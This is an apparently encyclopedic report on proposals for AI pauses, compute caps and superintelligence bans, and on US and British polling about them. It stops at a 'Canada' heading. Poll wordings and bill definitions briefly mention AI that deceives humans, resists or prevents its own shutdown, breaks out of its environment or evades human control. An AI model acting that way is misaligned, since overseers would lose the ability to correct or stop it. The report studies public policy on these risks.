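# Political support for global compute limits and AI pauses

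## What is being proposed, and what counts as support

Since 2023, scientists, legislators and campaigners have asked governments to slow, pause, cap or partly ban the development of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). In September 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies joined the calls for a slowdown. Polls usually find majorities in favour of some limits, yet the United States and China have adopted neither a pause nor a cap. Support is hard to assess partly because "limits" can refer to very different proposals. A voter who tells a pollster that AI should slow down and a scientist who signs a call for a ban may both be counted as supporting limits while agreeing on very little.

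Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In late 2026 these include the newest versions of Anthropic's Claude and the models of its rival OpenAI. Developers train such a model by running enormous quantities of text through a program and adjusting the program's internal numbers until its predictions improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP) and write it as a power of ten, so 10^26 is ten times as much as 10^25.

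### Why so many proposals aim at compute

Nobody can reliably tell in advance how dangerous a model will be, but a company knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, and large runs are hard to hide because they need so many chips. An H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations would take almost 8,000 years on one chip or about three months on 30,000. That many chips cost close to a billion dollars at 2025 prices and draw tens of megawatts of power.

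Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) base a verification scheme on these facts in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Governments would trace chips through a supply chain with few manufacturers, monitor power consumption and inspect the buildings. Outsiders already make rough counts of the world's AI computing power. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that it has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. New sites also take time to build. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and that the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale one is twelve months.

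A run of 10^24 operations would take 300 chips the same three months, and 300 chips are much easier to hide than 30,000. This helps explain why Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

### The ladder of demands

The main demands run roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Demand | What developers would have to do |
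|---|---|
| Transparency | Publish safety plans and report serious incidents |
| Mandatory testing | Submit models to required safety tests |
| Slowdown | Develop more capable models at a reduced pace, without a full halt |
| Conditional pause | Stop developing more capable models until a stated condition holds |
| Compute cap | Carry out no training run above a stated amount of compute |
| Superintelligence ban | Build no superintelligence, either ever or until stated conditions hold |

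In this report, superintelligence means AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Bills and polls define it differently, so the meaning of a "yes" to a ban depends on the definition used.

People who want transparency often don't support mandatory testing. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them, pay for yearly outside audits and be able to shut them down promptly. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and protects whistleblowers. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, observes that current law sets no standard a frontier model must meet before release. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by John Bailey for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, presents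 one argument for requiring only transparency at first: AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow, so mandated disclosure is the right place to start.

Newsom has since changed his position. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations for mandatory independent testing, a state power to order an emergency shutdown, and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

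Mandatory testing does not necessarily slow AI development. California legislators in both chambers passed SB 1047, which included tests and a shutdown capability but set no limit on how fast companies could build the next model.

A slowdown can let development continue. In December 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta and State Senator Josh Becker introduced a California bill to limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving labs may devote to recursive self-improvement, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). The state's emergency services office would adjust the limits every quarter. Larsen and Dean (2026) develop a similar idea in more detail in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. In their example, a company cuts research on new capabilities from 64% of its compute to 19%, and the share that serves customers rises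 from 19% to 51%. They estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a rapid loop of AI improving AI, by a year. They think this is most likely not enough and would use the year to put a more durable regime in place. Both proposals use the word "cap", but they limit how a company divides its compute, not the size of any single training run, so neither is a compute cap in the sense of the table.

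Someone can also support conditional halts with limits based on something other than compute. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that each lab adopt "common limits" and promise not to cross one until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a particular milestone. The limits would be based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, along with other measurements. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the contribution on Anthropic's behalf but found drawbacks in basing a limit on loss, including that it does not reflect the later stage of training, in which developers teach a model to solve science problems and write code.

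People can also support a compute cap without supporting a ban on superintelligence. Finke examines an agreement between the NATO states and China that would cap training compute, and recommends that a new organisation specify the conditions for relaxing the cap after a set period. Finke also points out that such a cap is not a pause, because developers would keep improving their models with better data and algorithms. Scher and colleagues do want to prevent superintelligence, potentially for decades, so they add restrictions on research to their cap.

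The order in the table is only rough, and the top of it can mislead. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. Someone could sign that and be content with every AI product now on sale. The cap that Scher and colleagues propose, at 10^24 operations, would restrict the current AI business much more. They put the training compute of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, at about 4 × 10^24. A person could consistently sign the statement and reject the cap.

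### Thresholds, caps and the figures in existing law

Two prominent laws contain compute thresholds, but neither caps how much compute a developer may use. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act also prohibits some uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring, regardless of compute.

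California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. Developers above the threshold must report a critical incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the purpose as producing evidence about AI risks that legislators can use to make later policy. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

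These are compute thresholds, because crossing one triggers duties, and a company that fulfills them may train a model a thousand times larger. A compute cap at the same number would make any run above it illegal. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues includes both a threshold and a cap. It would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations and prohibit runs above 10^24.

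Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, complicated all of these figures on December 4, 2026, when he said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, many of them considerably fewer. He added that public estimates have typically been too high. Four days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had objected that a proposed safety cutoff at 10^25 would burden smaller developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks placed leading models at roughly 10^27, a hundred times the proposed cutoff. Kaplan and Sacks could both be right about different models, but outsiders cannot check. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, argues that companies could publish the training compute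 of each model right away.

The consequence for thresholds is awkward but fixable. A model can be among the most capable and still fall below California's compute threshold. SB 53's model-specific duties then do not apply to it, even if the company remains subject to the law because of a larger model. The legislature partly anticipated this. The law's text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), includes a finding that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that new legislation may then be necessary. The state's Department of Technology must also advise, by January 1, 2027 and every year after, on whether to update the definition of a frontier model, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

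Caps face a harder problem, because a worldwide cap at 10^26 operations in 2026 would have allowed most of that year's Claude models. The day after Kaplan's disclosure, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called it "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on verifying compute, because an unmonitored cluster might soon supply enough compute for dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. The disclosure covers most Claude models, not all, and the strongest may well have used more than 10^26 operations. Nesov guessed that a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations would still take 10^26 with the newer, more efficient methods.

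Even on that more reassuring guess, the compute needed for a given ability fell by two thirds in about a year. A cap set by compute alone would therefore have to fall over time or be combined with limits on research into better methods. Such limits could still work by restricting compute, which Kaplan calls "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The Californian bill and the plan by Larsen and Dean both target research compute.

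### Four kinds of support

Evidence of support for any of these demands comes in four kinds, and they differ in what they cost the supporter.

People commit to nothing by answering a poll, and their answers can change with the phrasing of the question or the options offered (a question wording effect). Their answers also don't show how much the issue affects how they vote, which political scientists call salience. Finke cites several surveys but says only that public support for limiting AI development "appears plausible" in countries with data, such as the United States and the United Kingdom. Most countries have little data.

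People who sign a statement publicly commit themselves to its text. Signers select themselves, so even a very long list doesn't show what a population thinks. The texts also tend to be short, and people who signed the 2025 statement on superintelligence did not by doing so agree to chip inspections or a specific compute cap.

A proposal can lose support when legislators have to settle its definitions, exemptions and penalties for a bill or a vote. An early version of SB 53 passed a California Assembly committee 10–0. To meet opponents' concerns, the bill's backers then dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue at which a company counts as a large developer. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the law to technology industry lobbying. The committee vote is therefore poor evidence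 of support for the final text, which may not reflect what the ten members wanted.

Anthropic is a similar case outside the legislature. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower frontier development in a September 2026 essay, but the draft federal bill the company shared with congressional offices left out pacing. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, as saying the ideas were so new that the company was still working on "if or how" to turn them into policy language. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company promised changes after safety advocates complained that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

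A government's stated policy is what its executive says it will do or accept. It matters because binding regulation, meaning rules with legal penalties behind them, is seldom enacted when the executive opposes it. Newsom, for example, vetoed SB 1047 after both chambers of California's legislature had passed it. Stated policy is not law, however. The Governor of California's recommendations in November 2026 made support for mandatory testing the state's official position, but no developer has yet had to change anything because of them.

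### Timeline, March 2023 to December 2026

- March 2023: Researchers and technologists publish an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest.
- May 2023: AI scientists and company heads sign a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.
- August 2024: The EU's AI Act enters into force.
- September 2024: Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
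- August 2025: The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply.
- September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
- October 2025: Scientists and public figures launch the statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence.
- September 2026: Heads of the largest AI companies call for a slowdown. Newsom orders a review of California's AI safety laws.
- October 2026: Anthropic's draft federal bill leaks.
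- November 3, 2026: The United States holds midterm elections.
- November 18, 2026: California publishes its recommendations on testing, shutdown and self-improving AI.
- December 4, 2026: Anthropic discloses that most of its 2026 models used under 10^26 operations.
- December 7, 2026: Local press reports the Bonta–Becker bill on self-improving AI.

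## What Americans tell pollsters about pauses and bans

Polls usually find that more Americans support slowing or pausing AI development than oppose it, but the margin depends heavily on the other options offered. In June 2026, 63% of likely voters preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI to no regulation, but only 21% of the same voters chose the ban when the alternative was mandatory safety rules.

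Two polls from 2025 asked directly about a pause. The survey firm Verasight sponsored one itself and reported the results in *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the March 2023 open letter, published the other. Its report *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) summarises the results, and *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), by Bryson Gillette, the firm that did the interviews, gives the details.

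In September 2026, the progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, and the progressive news site Common Dreams reported the figures. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a poll from later that month by the AP-NORC Center, which the Associated Press runs with NORC at the University of Chicago. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) contains the June questions on bans and safety rules.

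| Pollster and sponsor | Dates | Sample | What respondents judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, for itself | July 30–August 4, 2025 | 1,509 adults, ±3.1 points | A temporary pause on AI that outperforms humans at most tasks, until regulation is stronger | 67% for, 16% against, 17% not sure |
| Bryson Gillette, for the Future of Life Institute | September 29–October 5, 2025 | 2,000 adults, ±2.2 points | An "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% for |
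| AI Policy Institute, for itself | June 10–11, 2026 | 1,007 likely voters, ±4.2 points | A temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute, for itself | June 10–11, 2026 | The same voters | The same ban, or mandatory guardrails | 21% ban, 66% guardrails |
| Data for Progress, reported by Common Dreams | Released September 9, 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters | A temporary pause on advanced AI together with a permanent superintelligence ban | 68% for, 25% against |
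| AP-NORC, reported by Labow | September 24–28, 2026 | 2,140 adults, ±2.9 points | The speed of AI development in the US | 64% too quick, 8% too slow |

### What the majorities agreed to

The two pauses from 2025 would end under very different conditions. Congress could end the one in Verasight's question by passing a tougher law, whereas the Future of Life Institute's would last until somebody proved advanced AI safe, which might take decades. Support for the two was nearly the same, so respondents probably reacted more to the idea of a pause than to the terms for lifting it. In Verasight's poll, 36% strongly favoured the pause, 31% somewhat favoured it and 5% strongly opposed it.

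Bryson Gillette asked people to rate several approaches one at a time, so the 64% who supported a pause in the Future of Life Institute's poll would not necessarily all choose it over regulation. In the same poll, 73% of respondents supported "slow, heavily regulated" development. At least 37% must therefore have supported both, although one lets development continue and the other stops it. Some people seem to have approved of most of the options. Among respondents who work in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development and at least as many supported heavy regulation, so at least a few must have supported both.

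Another question in the same survey is better evidence, because each respondent took a single position. It was about "superhuman" AI, defined as AI that significantly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Again, 64% opposed development under current conditions. This included 30% who said nobody should ever develop it, and most of the rest of the 64% wanted it only once it was shown to be safe and controllable. Only 5% of respondents wanted it as quickly as possible. For "expert-level" AI, which matches skilled professionals across a wide range of work, 57% opposed development under current conditions, including 17% who said never.

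Data for Progress asked about two measures at once. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a federal regulator has set safety rules. Common Dreams describes superintelligence in the bill as AI that can surpass human cognition and resist attempts to shut it down. Voters who liked the pause but disliked a permanent ban had to give one answer for both, so the 68% can't be divided between the two measures.

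People who tell AP-NORC that AI is developing too quickly haven't endorsed any policy. In that poll, 27% thought the pace was about right (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports almost the same headline figure for February, 63%, but 16% were not sure. Excluding them, 75% said "too quickly", compared with about 65% for AP-NORC. The similar headline figures don't show that opinion was stable between February and September, and an Economist/YouGov poll in May put the share at 71% (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

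Most respondents still favor caution when a poll question mentions a possible drawback. In a December 2025 Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, 8 in 10 chose a careful approach to AI development and 2 in 10 chose rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). In the 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if that slowed progress, and 23% preferred rapid advances (The Daily Beast, *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*). The Harris wording favors the cautious answer, since few people would oppose getting AI right, and neither question included how much slower progress would be.

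*Instead of Listening to Americans*, a press release from the progressive campaign group Demand Progress, shows a larger gap. In its poll, 79% of voters wanted companies to prove their systems safe before releasing them, compared with 57% who wanted more government oversight "even if it means slower AI progress". The mention of slower progress may explain some of the 22-point difference. The demands also differ, and some people who want proof of safety may not want the government to judge it.

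### What happens when there is a middle option

A yes-or-no question about a pause leaves out the option most governments are considering, which is to regulate AI while development continues. Polls that include a middle option find much less support for stopping. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, on a poll from September 2026, reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it, even though most of them worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

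The AI Policy Institute ran the most thorough test, asking Americans to compare three policies in pairs. Under "no regulation", users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity. Under "regulatory guardrails", companies would have to build safety measures into their most advanced models. The third policy, a ban, would make it illegal "for the time being" to build anything more powerful than existing systems, until research proved that more powerful ones would be safe. Respondents preferred guardrails to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to the ban by 66% to 21%. They preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%.

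The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) interprets the support for a ban as "a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition". That fits the numbers, but the wording unfairly favored the guardrails option by saying that guardrails would address extreme risks, including by preventing AI from "evading human control". People who support a ban often do so because they think nobody knows how to build such guardrails. Respondents who took the question at face value had little reason to choose the ban, since the guardrails option offered its main benefit without giving up better AI.

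Another result from the same poll supports this reading. 82% agreed, and 8% disagreed, that companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, which is in substance also a conditional halt. At least 61% of the sample agreed with this statement but did not pick the ban over guardrails. Those answers can be consistent. These voters may want AI kept under control and believe that guardrails will do it, or they may object to stopping at today's level but not at the human level. People also tend to agree with statements that come without an alternative.

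The Searchlight Institute, a Democratic think tank, got a similar result for regulation but a very different one for a ban. According to the Greek Courier (2026), a blog that reposts news stories, Americans in its poll preferred regulating AI to banning further research by 62% to 18%, but split almost evenly between a ban (30%) and unregulated development (34%). The AI Policy Institute's ban did twice as well against no rules, but it was a temporary halt that would leave current products on sale, whereas Searchlight asked about an end to further research. Both polls found that Americans prefer regulation to a ban, but the appeal of a ban by itself depends on what it would forbid and for how long.

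### How wording effects compare with sampling error

Researchers noticed this problem almost as soon as polling on a pause began. After the March 2023 open letter, YouGov asked Americans about pausing certain kinds of AI development, using three versions of the question. Support ranged from 58% to 61%, with 19% to 23% opposed. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, put a reworded version to 2,444 adults. One of YouGov's versions had mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders signed the letter, while Rethink Priorities said that "some" had and added that others disagreed. Support fell to 51%, with 25% opposed, 20% neutral and 4% who didn't know.

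Rethink Priorities suggested that its more neutral wording might explain the lower figure. It may, but 60% of people still supported the pause in one version of YouGov's question that also included a short statement of the opposing case. Rethink Priorities also recruited its respondents elsewhere, through the online platform Prolific. A better test would randomly assign different wordings to people from a single sample.

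The same report describes a much larger discrepancy. Monmouth University found that only 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm, whereas Rethink Priorities found that 48% did. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have brought hostile robots to mind. Rethink Priorities also offered a finer scale of answers, which let people say they leaned only slightly one way.

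Sampling error is small by comparison. If a pollster surveys 1,300 people chosen at random and half favour a pause, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,300), or 2.7 percentage points. About 95 in 100 such polls would land within 2.7 points of the true figure. Real margins are wider because pollsters count some respondents more heavily than others to match the population. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), with a sample of 1,320, reports a margin of 3.5 points after allowing for this weighting.

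Here is how far the answers moved when pollsters changed the question:

| What changed | Support | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov's three versions of the pause question, 2023 | 58% to 61% | 3 points |
| YouGov's versions compared with that of Rethink Priorities, 2023 | 58–61% and 51% | 7 to 10 points |
| Ban on local data centres, against centres without AI rules or with guardrails, 2026 | 57% and 38% | 19 points |
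| Ban on more powerful AI, against no regulation or guardrails, 2026 | 63% and 21% | 42 points |

The last spread is more than 15 times the 2.7-point margin of error, and 10 times the AI Policy Institute's own margin of 4.2. Sampling error can't explain any of it, since the same people answered both questions. At least 42% of them picked the ban in one question but not the other. Small changes in phrasing, like those between YouGov's versions, mattered much less than which alternative to the ban was offered.

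The stated margin also excludes errors from who gets into the sample. The AI Policy Institute recruited volunteers from online panels and found young voters the least concerned about AI, with 41% of those aged 18 to 34 more concerned than excited, against 73% of those 65 and over. Annenberg, which uses a probability-based panel, found nearly the reverse in its summer survey, where 47% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. Concern and expected effects are different measures, but they shouldn't change with age in opposite directions. One possible reason is that young people in volunteer panels often answer carelessly, though the AI Policy Institute gave less weight to respondents who failed its attention checks.

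Rethink Priorities raised a more basic worry, that people may give "pseudo-opinions" on a topic they have hardly thought about. Annenberg has some evidence on this, because 1,241 people answered its questions in both late winter and summer 2026. The correlation between their two answers (1 is perfect consistency, 0 is no relationship) was 0.55 on data centres near them, 0.64 on AI's effect on the country, and 0.66 on how often they used AI, which they presumably knew. Their opinions were therefore about as stable as their reports of their own behaviour, and more stable than random answers would be. The survey has no such test for opinions on a pause or a ban.

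### The few questions about compute

Very few pollsters have asked about limits on compute, even though many proposals depend on them. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analyses the survey with the closest question, which ran from May to July 2023. In it, 1,099 adults rated their support for "a global ban on data centers that are large enough to train" AI smarter than humans. The average was 4.64 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

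That is mild support, since 4 is the midpoint of the seven-point scale, and opinions varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.94. A ban on developing artificial general intelligence smarter than humans scored 4.66, and government regulation to slow AI development scored 4.90. Respondents supported the compute ban about as much as the ban on smarter-than-human AI, and slightly less than regulation to slow development.

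The survey asked about slowdown regulation twice, once in favour and once against, which helps show whether people were agreeing with whatever they read. Average agreement with the statement opposing regulation was 3.40, equivalent to 4.60 in favour when the scale is reversed. If a habit of agreeing pushed both answers up equally, it added about 0.15 to each. Subtracting that from average support for the compute ban would still leave about 4.5, so the habit would explain only a small part of that support.

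People who saw AI as dangerous were much more likely to support the bans. Bullock and colleagues' statistical model explained between 20% and 28% of the variation in answers using demographics and trust alone, and 46% once they added perceived risk. The survey can't show whether people supported a ban because they saw AI as dangerous or called AI dangerous after deciding to oppose it.

Pollsters ask more often about local data centres, but those questions don't measure support for limits on total computing power. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, voters preferred no local data centres to centres without AI-specific rules by 57% to 21%. When the centres came with guardrails and job protections, 47% accepted them and 38% still wanted none. People could oppose a nearby data centre because of electricity bills, noise or its appearance. They may be satisfied if the developer builds it in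 the next state instead, which would leave the world's computing power unchanged.

None of these questions is about a limit on the size of a training run. A compute cap could be less popular than a ban on "smarter than human" AI. People asked about a cap as low as the one Scher and colleagues propose would have to consider giving up improvements to products they already use, rather than a hypothetical machine.

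### Party differences and trust in the parties

Democrats supported limits more than Republicans did in most of the 2026 polls, but the gap varied with the question. In AP-NORC's poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly. Data for Progress found that 72% of Democrats, 70% of independents and third-party voters, and 63% of Republicans supported the Sanders–Casar proposal. The parties' support was almost identical (84% and 83%) for the AI Policy Institute's statement about holding off until companies can demonstrate control. Given a choice between a ban and guardrails, 26% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans chose the ban.

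Party seems to have mattered less in 2023, or even had the opposite effect. Rethink Priorities found no relation between political identity and support for a pause, and Bullock and colleagues found that conservatives were slightly more favourable to bans on advanced AI. The questions differed from those asked in 2026, so these results are only weak evidence of a change.

Voters who agree on slowing AI have little confidence in either party to do it. In AP-NORC's September poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21% trusted the Republicans more, while 39% trusted neither to do a good job. Only 31% approved of President Trump's handling of AI, and 67% disapproved. An NBC News poll had found much the same in March. According to a second repost in The Greek Courier (2026), 20% thought Republicans were better at dealing with AI and 19% thought Democrats were, while 33% said neither was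 good at it and 24% said they were about the same.

Americans also disagree about who should oversee AI. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 28% of voters chose the technology industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. When Annenberg asked whether the federal government or the states should lead, 52% chose the federal government and 15% the states, but a third were not sure. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, international scientific organisations came first and national agencies a close second. These answers imply different laws, so even if most Americans support "regulation", there may not be a majority for any particular bill.

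### Has opinion moved since 2023?

Rethink Priorities found 51% support for a pause in 2023, and Data for Progress found 68% support for a different proposal in 2026. The questions and samples also differed, and wording alone can produce a gap that large, so the two figures don't establish that support grew by a third. To show a change with any confidence, a pollster has to repeat the same question.

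The repeated questions here measure general attitudes toward AI, and none asks about a pause or a ban. Fox News has asked how worried people are about AI. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac University question about harm in daily life, and Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports a similar one from Gallup and Bentley University.

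| Series | Answer | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, in Balara | Extremely or very worried about AI | 56% (late 2023) | 63% (December 2025) |
| Quinnipiac, in Bloomberg Law | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) |
| Bentley–Gallup, in Semafor | AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | Nearly 40% (2026) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Oppose new data centres in their area | 49% (February–March 2026) | 61% (June–July 2026) |
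| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% (February–March 2026) | 68% (June–July 2026) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | AI's effect on the US will be negative | 42% (February–March 2026) | 39% (June–July 2026) |

From 2023 to 2025, the share of voters very worried about AI rose by 7 points in the Fox News polls, yet Gallup (2026) describes attitudes as improving over the same years. Both could be right, since people can worry more about AI while also finding it more useful.

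The direction is clearer after that, as both the Quinnipiac and Bentley–Gallup series became markedly more negative between 2025 and 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found that a slight majority thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. Lack of familiarity doesn't obviously explain the shift, because Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that 72% had used a major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024.

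Annenberg's figures suggest that general attitudes then levelled off, at least for a few months. Changes in views on regulation and on AI's effect on the country were too small to distinguish from chance. But opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points in four months, with increases among both Democrats (57% to 69%) and Republicans (39% to 54%). This second survey ended in July 2026, so it can't show whether the company heads' September call for a slowdown changed anyone's mind.

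### What a sponsor's interest does and doesn't discredit

Several sponsors wanted a particular answer. The Future of Life Institute has campaigned for a pause since 2023. Demand Progress published its numbers in an attack on Senator Ted Cruz, and Data for Progress, a progressive firm, asked about a progressive bill. Sponsors can choose the question and the alternatives, and they can withhold disappointing results, so outsiders don't know how many polls went unpublished.

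The Future of Life Institute's 64% is credible as an answer to the question it asked, even though the institute has an interest in the result. Verasight, which sells surveys and has no obvious stake in AI policy, found slightly more support for a pause. AP-NORC and Pew, which don't campaign on AI, found majorities of about the same size who think AI is moving too fast. The institute also claims in its summary that the preference for strong oversight gives policymakers "a clear mandate". The mandate for a pause is less clear, because a pause was not among the top three approaches for adults overall. Heavily regulated development came first, followed by regulation like that for pharmaceuticals and for software.

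A sponsor's interest can also affect the analysis. The institute's summary says people who know more about AI tend to demand tighter safeguards. Bryson Gillette measured knowledge with a quiz on what AI can already do that gave credit for saying AI can deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown. People who believe those things have more reason to want safeguards, so some of the connection comes from how the quiz measured knowledge.

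The AI Policy Institute reports that its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached", but the full text of the questions comparing guardrails with no regulation and with a ban contains no counterargument. When the institute did include one, support was lower. After hearing that critics feared slower American development and too much government influence, 59% supported government safety testing and 23% opposed it.

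Publishing the questions is the best protection against a sponsor's bias because it lets readers catch problems like these. Verasight and the AI Policy Institute published theirs. Common Dreams reported Data for Progress' percentages without the question wording, so the 68% for the Sanders–Casar proposal deserves less weight than Verasight's 67% for a pause, even though the Data for Progress poll is more recent and concerns an actual bill.

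## Public opinion in other countries

Outside the United States, polls on stopping AI development are scarce. YouGov has asked Britons about banning smarter-than-human AI, and a German poll included a question about slowing AI development. Most other surveys cover regulation, risk or optimism.

### Britain

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants binding limits on superintelligence, commissioned the most direct British questions from YouGov. In October 2023, 60% supported an international treaty to ban "smarter-than-human" AI, according to ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023). YouGov surveyed another 2,344 adults on January 16–17, 2025, and ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) lists support for a range of measures:

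| Measure | Support |
|---|---|
| A safety regime for AI development | 87% |
| Mandatory testing of advanced models by the government's AI Safety Institute | 82% |
| Monitoring large compute clusters | 76% |
| Prohibiting AI that could break out of its environment | 75% |
| Halting the quick development of superintelligence | 73% |
| A licensing regime | 71% |
| Prohibiting AI that could recursively self-improve | 63% |
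| Prohibiting AI that could become smarter than humans | 60% |

Support falls as the measures get closer to a ban. If everyone answered every question, at least 27% of the sample wanted a safety regime but did not support prohibiting smarter-than-human AI. Of these results, the 76% support for monitoring compute clusters is the closest to support for a compute cap, but a government can monitor clusters without limiting their use.

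ControlAI summarises the questions instead of quoting them, which matters most for the 73%. People who want to halt the "quick" development of superintelligence might accept slow development, so this figure is harder to interpret than the 60% and could reflect support for a pause or only for a slowdown. In *Brits Want to Ban ‘Smarter Than Human’ AI*, Perrigo (2025) wrote in TIME that the results show the public wants far stricter rules than its government does.

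A 2024 survey with a different sponsor suggests that this support does not extend to a ban on new AI research. The polling firm Public First found that only 21% of British adults thought trying to create superintelligence was a good idea, and 40% hadn't known that leading AI labs were trying. Most respondents backed rules such as labels on AI-generated content and legal liability for AI companies. However, *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI* (2024), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, reports that a ban on new AI research was the only policy that more people opposed than supported. This is consistent with ControlAI's polls, since a ban on research would also stop work on medical tools and better translation. Americans in the Searchlight Institute's poll were similarly lukewarm about ending further research.

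In an April 2026 survey by King's College London, a majority wanted close regulation of AI firms even if it slowed development and innovation (*One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds*). Elena Simperl, who directs the university's AI institute, concluded that "the British public isn't asking us to slow down on AI" but wants it done better (Greenberg, in *70% of UK Public Concerned About the Economic Impact of AI*). The regulation question doesn't fully support that conclusion, because people who would accept slower development for the sake of regulation have neither asked for a slowdown nor rejected one.

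British attitudes to AI have become slightly more negative since 2023. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* reports that the share who see more risks than benefits in AI rose from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026. The June figure predates the company heads' warnings in September 2026. YouGov published new polling that month, titled *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*.

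### Canada

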